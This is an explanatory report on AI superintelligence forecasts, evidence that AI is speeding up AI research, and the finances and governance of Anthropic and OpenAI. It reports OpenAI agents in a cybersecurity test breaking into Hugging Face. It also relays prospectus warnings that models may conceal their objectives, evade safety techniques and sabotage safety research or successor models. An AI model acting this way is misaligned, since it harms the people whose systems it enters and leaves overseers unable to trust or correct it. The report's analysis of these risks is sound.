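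A target also differs from an ordinary forecast because the person who sets it can help make it come true. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so meeting one of them would be better evidence that OpenAI can plan its work than that Altman can make accurate forecasts.

A public deadline could tempt a company to cut corners. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, but still announced the intern on time.

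### Why benefits arrive more slowly

Most predictions about benefits have later dates. Altman places abundance in the 2030s, and Amodei's and Hassabis's dates for curing disease fall in the same decade. The leaders' fair record of predicting what AI can do does not show that they are right about its benefits, because a capable model must still be developed into a useful product.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that even these estimates may be too high.

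Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

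Events mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. AI has increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the number of programs they release, and no AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. But adoption is not always slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for at most 3.5% of American working hours in 2024. The Epoch AI and Ipsos survey found that by August 2026, one in five employed Americans had shifted work from other people to AI.

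They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but it may fail within a year.

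Their theory applies least well to the AI companies. These companies have the most eager users of AI, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let it write their code or run their experiments. If AI speeds up AI research first, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits without delaying more powerful systems.

### Whether current methods can reach superintelligence

In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised a more basic objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. In his view, making large language models bigger will not be nearly enough, and many key innovations are missing. AI companies expect their models to find those innovations themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted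 since the 1960s, when I. J. Good wrote about it.

Many researchers have shared his doubts about scale. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey, taken before the mathematical results of 2026, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Two months after Newport wrote, METR published better evidence on self-improvement. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

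These numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

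Even a 1.3-times speed-up would make self-improvement hard to dismiss as futurist speculation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, so Anthropic is not relying on size alone. AI may already be helping to find some of the innovations Newport says are missing.

His doubt about reaching superintelligence has held up better. Faster research does not show how far away superintelligence is, or whether language models can reach it. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as does mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Nobody can check a research strategy or a hospital's plans that way, so success at proofs may not carry over to them.

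Newport also questions whether money is the main reason for the companies' haste. He calls the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in reckless, and says OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added to the pressure. But after talking to people connected with the companies, he now believes the companies' commitment to superintelligence explains more of their irresponsible behaviour than money does. The two motives are hard to separate, because company leaders who believe superintelligence is near also have reason to expect a fortune from it.

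### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast by people who do not sell AI. Published in April 2025, it describes how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent before the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later.

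Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful for writing software that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that three months later he had moved the date to mid-2028.

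In August 2026 the group graded its scenario and found that real progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as it had predicted. The group had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026. It had wrongly expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it had overestimated how well AI companies would protect their systems. It was most wrong about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

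Then METR's findings changed the group's mind. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

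Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. Such a large surprise is a reason to distrust the model, whether its next forecast is earlier or later. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but a forecast that can move by a year or more within a few months gives governments little idea of how long they have to prepare.

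In a joint article in late 2025, members of the group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a much more general system. They also agreed that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal at all. Much of their disagreement is about when it will be built.

### Whether the promises are a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies keep AGI "on the horizon" because it attracts investment. It says the idea is too vague to dispute easily, yet grand enough that it seems to justify any cost, and that it gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI people already use. James O'Sullivan makes a similar charge in the magazine *Noema*, and AI Now also applies it to the companies' warnings of danger.

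The timing of some predictions looks suspicious. TechSpot noted that Altman wrote of a "few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise at least $6 billion. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that Altman announced the research targets on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of his statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future.

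This is weak evidence, because OpenAI raises money so often that almost any forecast would fall near a deal. A sales pitch can also be true, as the mathematical results show. The charge that these predictions are sales pitches best fits the vaguest ones. "A few thousand days" could excite investors without ever being proved wrong, whereas OpenAI risked embarrassment within a year by setting the intern target.

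This applies even more to the promised benefits. AI Now says that people who used to offer technology as a cure for social problems at least had to show how it would work, while AGI's promoters merely assert that it will. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate because he thought AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. AI Now also describes an American programme of the 1980s that spent $1 billion on similarly ambitious AI, hoping for similar military and commercial gains, and failed by its own standards.

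The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell also expect superintelligence soon. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, which is unlikely to appeal to investors, although short forecasts make its cause more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below half. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

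These people do agree, but their views are less independent than they look, because most of them were reacting to METR's report. That report was also the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecast. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company, and it depended on Anthropic for access and data. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation of the findings implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not work on that report and had not seen the unredacted version.

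Outsiders have to take much of the best evidence on trust. An executive who exaggerates in an interview risks some embarrassment, but a company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can be sued.

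## What Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. A prospectus, or S-1, describes a company's finances, plans and risks, and a company must file one before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

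A prospectus is also a sales document. In the accompanying video, Amodei told investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the industry does this right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). But Anthropic also had to disclose what it owes, what could go wrong and who controls the company, in detail that executives rarely give in interviews.

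### Revenue and losses

Anthropic earns about four-fifths of its revenue from usage-based charges for its Claude models and the rest from subscriptions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for the second quarter, the third quarter and the first half of the year. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

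| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, but if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year.

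Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reads this as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper rivals.

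The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from an accounting rule. Some investors had made loans to Anthropic that they could later exchange for shares. The right to exchange them became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as an expense.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) calls the company "nowhere near profitable", while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it profitable and cites $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, so it was close to breaking even, but its much larger bills are still to come.

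### Thirteen years of revenue

By 2 November Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. They had also grown fast. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters in late September had $518 billion of such obligations, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of contract.

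The payments stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the schedule:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. This presumably includes the first $69.8 billion.
- Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The first year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at the current rate. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. The next table shows the steady growth rate, starting from third-quarter revenue, at which the payments in that period would equal a given share of revenue.

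| Share of revenue that goes to the commitments | Growth needed per year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 21% | $142 billion |
| Three-quarters | 33% | $207 billion |
| Half | 52% | $348 billion |

Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That is near the middle row, where about a quarter of revenue would be left for staff, any other computing and profit. To become very profitable, the company would probably have to exceed its reported target or get out of some of the contracts.

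It may be able to do both. About $213.8 billion of the total comes from arrangements that Anthropic or the supplier can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. Leaving these out reduces the 13 years to 10. But the total also omits another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price.

Nobody can say with much confidence which row is realistic. Before the amendment, the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated that next year's revenue could be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, or $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates it measured from the company's short history. Anthropic would almost reach its 2030 target three years early with the higher revenue, but would have little left after paying its suppliers with the lower.

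### Why fixed costs reward speed

Some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the computing whether or not it uses it. If a safety problem made the company hold back a new model, and revenue stayed at $17.0 billion for one more quarter instead of growing by another 47%, Anthropic would take in about $7.9 billion less. It would still owe the payments it has already promised, which average $17.5 billion a quarter over the coming year.

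Short-term computing pushed Anthropic into a loss, and the company plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. Anthropic would then be less able to cut its costs if it slowed down than a company that rented all its computing by the month.

Anthropic can still afford to delay for months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale in November brought in nearly $80 billion more. Together these would cover the first year's commitments about three times over. Anthropic could also use idle chips for safety research, or to serve customers who are happy with its existing models. The greater danger to its business is that customers would leave for a rival's newer model during the delay and not come back.

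### The suppliers' bets

The money goes mostly to larger technology companies, several of which also own part of Anthropic. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud computing over ten years. Anthropic also rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the filing and the amendment.

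Critics call such deals circular, because part of what Amazon earns from Anthropic is money Amazon invested in it. The criticism is fair, but Amazon's $33 billion would cover at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

The suppliers are also making large commitments. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported the same month that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, including data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The building boom has given Alphabet and Meta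 negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a reason for spending on this scale in a podcast interview in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but the risk of building too slowly was greater. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, the company would be badly placed for what he considers the most important technology in history.

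This is reasonable if being late would cost Meta more than a few hundred billion dollars. But every large company can reason the same way, and they cannot all be first. Together they may build far more than customers will pay for, even if each company's decision made sense on its own. Zuckerberg's comparison also includes only what Meta might lose. A company that counted the risk to everyone else might choose a different pace.

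### Whether it is a bubble

Anthropic set the price range for its initial public offering during a sell-off in AI shares. The range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Demand was strong, however. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public.

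The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97, which valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The valuation would be about $1.75 trillion if it included shares Anthropic may still have to issue, which is why published valuations differ so much.

Those who see a bubble point to the debt used to build data centres and to how far AI companies' spending commitments exceed their current sales. If AI companies could not pay, their suppliers would still owe money for buildings and equipment they had ordered because of those commitments.

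Anthropic's customers keep buying more, whereas many internet companies of the late 1990s had very little revenue when they went public. Customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it, and roughly 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the past year.

Both sides could be right. The internet did change the economy, but many of the companies that laid its cables went bankrupt because their debts came due before the traffic arrived. An AI company with fixed payments faces the same risk, so it needs powerful AI to be profitable soon. If investors lost confidence, they might slow the race by refusing to pay for more data centres, but they might also make a struggling company more willing to release a model before it had finished testing it.

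### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion a year. That is nearly the size of the US economy and about a quarter of the world's, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*.

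Anthropic reportedly estimated its market by adding up the work AI models could do, rather than what businesses now spend on software. Alex Brunicki, an investor whom Nolan interviewed, said that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is essentially what employers pay people to write code. The same reasoning applies to law, accounting and engineering.

Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the estimate "nonsense". Brunicki thinks professional investors will treat it more as a mission statement and make their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products, though small investors may take it literally. Uber made a similar estimate in 2019, claiming a $6 trillion market by counting the value of every mile people travelled by car or public transport.

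Another problem with the estimate is that employers would hand work to AI largely because it was cheaper, and the more they saved, the less AI companies would earn. If AI did all $30 trillion of work at a tenth of the price, its sellers would receive $3 trillion in total, which is also the annual income Amodei has imagined for AI companies and their suppliers. That would still be about 44 times Anthropic's current revenue.

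The share price could make sense even if Anthropic is not about to win a race to a "godlike" superintelligence, although Gruber, a technology writer, argues otherwise. Suppose that revenue reached $348 billion in 2030, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, with half going to the commitments and 30% to other costs. The remaining profit of about $70 billion would be a return of about 5% a year on a $1.3 trillion company. Alphabet had revenue of about $348 billion in 2024, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed in business.

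Investors have to believe that revenue will grow by about 50% a year until the end of the decade, even if they don't expect a single winner. That growth rate leaves little room for a long pause.

### AI that builds AI

In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

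Most prospectuses warn about competition, but Anthropic has an unusual view of what the competition is about. An ordinary software company that falls a year behind can catch up by hiring more programmers, whereas an AI company may never catch up if a rival's AI is already building better AI, as in the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965.

In the November amendment, Anthropic added that its internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That phrase comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Rijo explains that crossing this threshold would trigger extra safety rules. The statement is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

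The company also warns that the same process could go wrong without anyone noticing. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the next generation of models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These quotations come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

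The most worrying part of the prospectus is that Anthropic plans to rely more and more on its models to do its research, while warning that it may become less able to tell whether those models are trustworthy.

### The warning of catastrophe

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It describes systems that might act harmfully "independently and at scale without human intervention". It also lists the risks of misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and of AI concentrating wealth and power.

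About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they read about before buying. The warning of catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz complains that the company plays the danger down, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more alarming than anything Nolan or Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus.

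Anthropic warns in the prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If the damage exceeded everything the company owned, Anthropic could not pay for all of it. Its shareholders would lose only what they had invested, and the victims would bear the rest. Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an externality, and this one could be larger than the value of any company.

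### What Anthropic promises to do alone

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training, regardless of what other companies did, if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

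Anthropic reasons that if the careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

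The argument has some force, because nobody would be safer if Anthropic stopped for a year and its customers moved to a company that tested its models less. But the first condition makes the remaining promise hard to apply. Bostrom noted that no company is clearly ahead, and the promise doesn't bind a company that is level with its rivals or slightly behind. Anthropic's leaders also decide whether the condition applies.

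Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, but Anthropic tells investors it will take only some of the steps on its own, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects.

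This status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to force them to do so. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with enough shares can sue over how directors balance the two. Someone harmed by an AI system could not sue under this rule on the grounds that the directors had neglected humanity.

Control of the votes matters more, and Anthropic has divided it in an unusual way:

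- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.
- The seven co-founders, through a single special share, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Everyone else who holds voting shares has the other 49.9%.

Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share gives its holder any of the profits. The founders also own ordinary shares, and Fortune reported in October that each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

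Public shareholders therefore cannot choose any director without the founders' agreement. If they wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety and release models faster, they could not vote for it. Most listed companies have no protection like this.

However, Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks it is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders and employees also have the most to gain from a high share price. The arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors fairly well, but it depends heavily on the founders continuing to put that mission first.

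### Whether it will give up revenue for safety

Anthropic cites several occasions when it gave up money on principle. It says it held back its first chatbot in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid setting off a race. In February 2026 Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

That month Anthropic also refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic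 warns investors that it may also lose other customers because of the dispute.

These decisions were expensive enough to be more than public relations. But the 2026 decisions concerned who may use the models and for what. They did not require Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, and a company can refuse to work on autonomous weapons while building superintelligence as fast as it can. The 2022 delay is much closer to what a company would have to do if its model were dangerous, but Anthropic was then a small private company with hardly any revenue, and it had not yet promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers.

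Even Mowshowitz, who expects the founders to stay in charge, thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He sees this as an effort to sound like a normal company. If he is right, some people who bought shares in November may be surprised later, and Anthropic will find it harder to disappoint investors it has reassured.

Shareholders can put pressure on a company without winning a vote. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price would make it harder to keep researchers whom rivals want to hire. If it needs to sell more shares to pay for computing, a low price would force it to give up more of the company for each dollar raised.

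The contracts put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. The founders can ignore an angry shareholder for years, but the contracts require the company to pay $69.8 billion in the next twelve months, whatever anyone thinks. Anthropic signed them before it sold any shares to the public.

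## OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a company seeking public investors

Unlike Anthropic, which has been a for-profit company from the start, OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, with Altman and Musk among its founders. It set unusually strict limits on how financial incentives could influence its actions, but has since dropped or loosened several of them. In June 2026, it took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public.

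### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

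A company that expected to keep this promise would have less reason to cut corners to stay ahead, because losing to a careful rival would still count as success. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody else who could decide whether a rival was careful enough or close enough for the promise to apply.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Sharing might stop one company from becoming too powerful, but it doesn't give anyone more time for safety work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, so it is unclear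 whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise.

### The cap on profits

By March 2019 OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than planned, and expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn money from the subsidiary up to a limit, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

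An investor who put in $10 million, the example TechCrunch used, could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was partly a safety measure. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Suppose a risky launch could raise the same stake's earnings from $3 billion to $30 billion. The investor would gain $27 billion without a cap, but with the cap would gain nothing and have no reason to push for the launch. But an investor whose stake had earned only $200 million would be far below the limit and have as much interest in fast growth as a shareholder in any other company.

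OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits" by then. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects these details, along with 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in less than four years.

### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI wrote at the time that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus. Instead, it would license some of its technology to Microsoft, but not AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2019) that the company could also refuse to license anything if doing so would go against its mission.

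This exception let OpenAI, in principle, keep its most powerful systems out of commercial hands. It also meant that a great deal of money depended on the definition of "AGI", and the Charter's definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information, quoted by Willison, reported the terms of an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under those terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

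Under that definition, a system that outperformed every scientist would not have been AGI unless it could also make that much money. The definition protected Microsoft from losing its rights before earning its full return, and did not depend on whether a system was safe.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim to have reached AGI. They dropped this requirement six months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI keeps paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Reaching AGI would no longer change the terms of the contract.

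### The 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic, and removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft holds roughly 27% and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All of the owners now have ordinary shares, whose value can grow without limit.

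Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from this depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped investors could have taken a total of $100 billion, as the 2023 agreement implies, and the nonprofit would have received everything after that.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
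| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if AI becomes as valuable as Altman expects. The example somewhat overstates what the nonprofit would have received under the old terms, because later investors and employees had claims too. If all the caps together came to $1 trillion, the two columns would be equal at profits of $1.35 trillion. New share sales will shrink the Foundation's 26%, but it will receive a significant number of extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year.

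For safety, the change in incentives matters more than how the money is divided. Under the caps on investors' returns, most of a fortune in the trillions would have gone to a charity, whereas now the people who fund and build the systems gain from every extra dollar.

OpenAI replies that the nonprofit is still in charge. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI negotiated the plan for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company made several changes as a result. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) also announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks.

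This control is real, but the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company they were supposed to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. The nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

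Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission, a change critics have emphasized. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the change to the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, which cut the mission to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The removal is weak evidence that the company's attitude to safety changed, because the mission in the 2018 Charter did not include "safely" either.

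### Finances

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of that spending went to research and development. Even without that, the company would have spent about $2 billion more than it took in.

Revenue has since grown quickly without bringing a profit any closer. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives the latest figures:

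| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion |

The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which added another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news page. On a similar adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the quarter, while Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents. Anthropic's revenue was also 70% higher, partly because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners.

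Investors have covered the losses so far. Earlier in 2026 they put in $122 billion, the largest private funding round on record, at a valuation of $852 billion. That would cover almost three years of losses at the third-quarter rate, although losses are not quite the same as cash spending.

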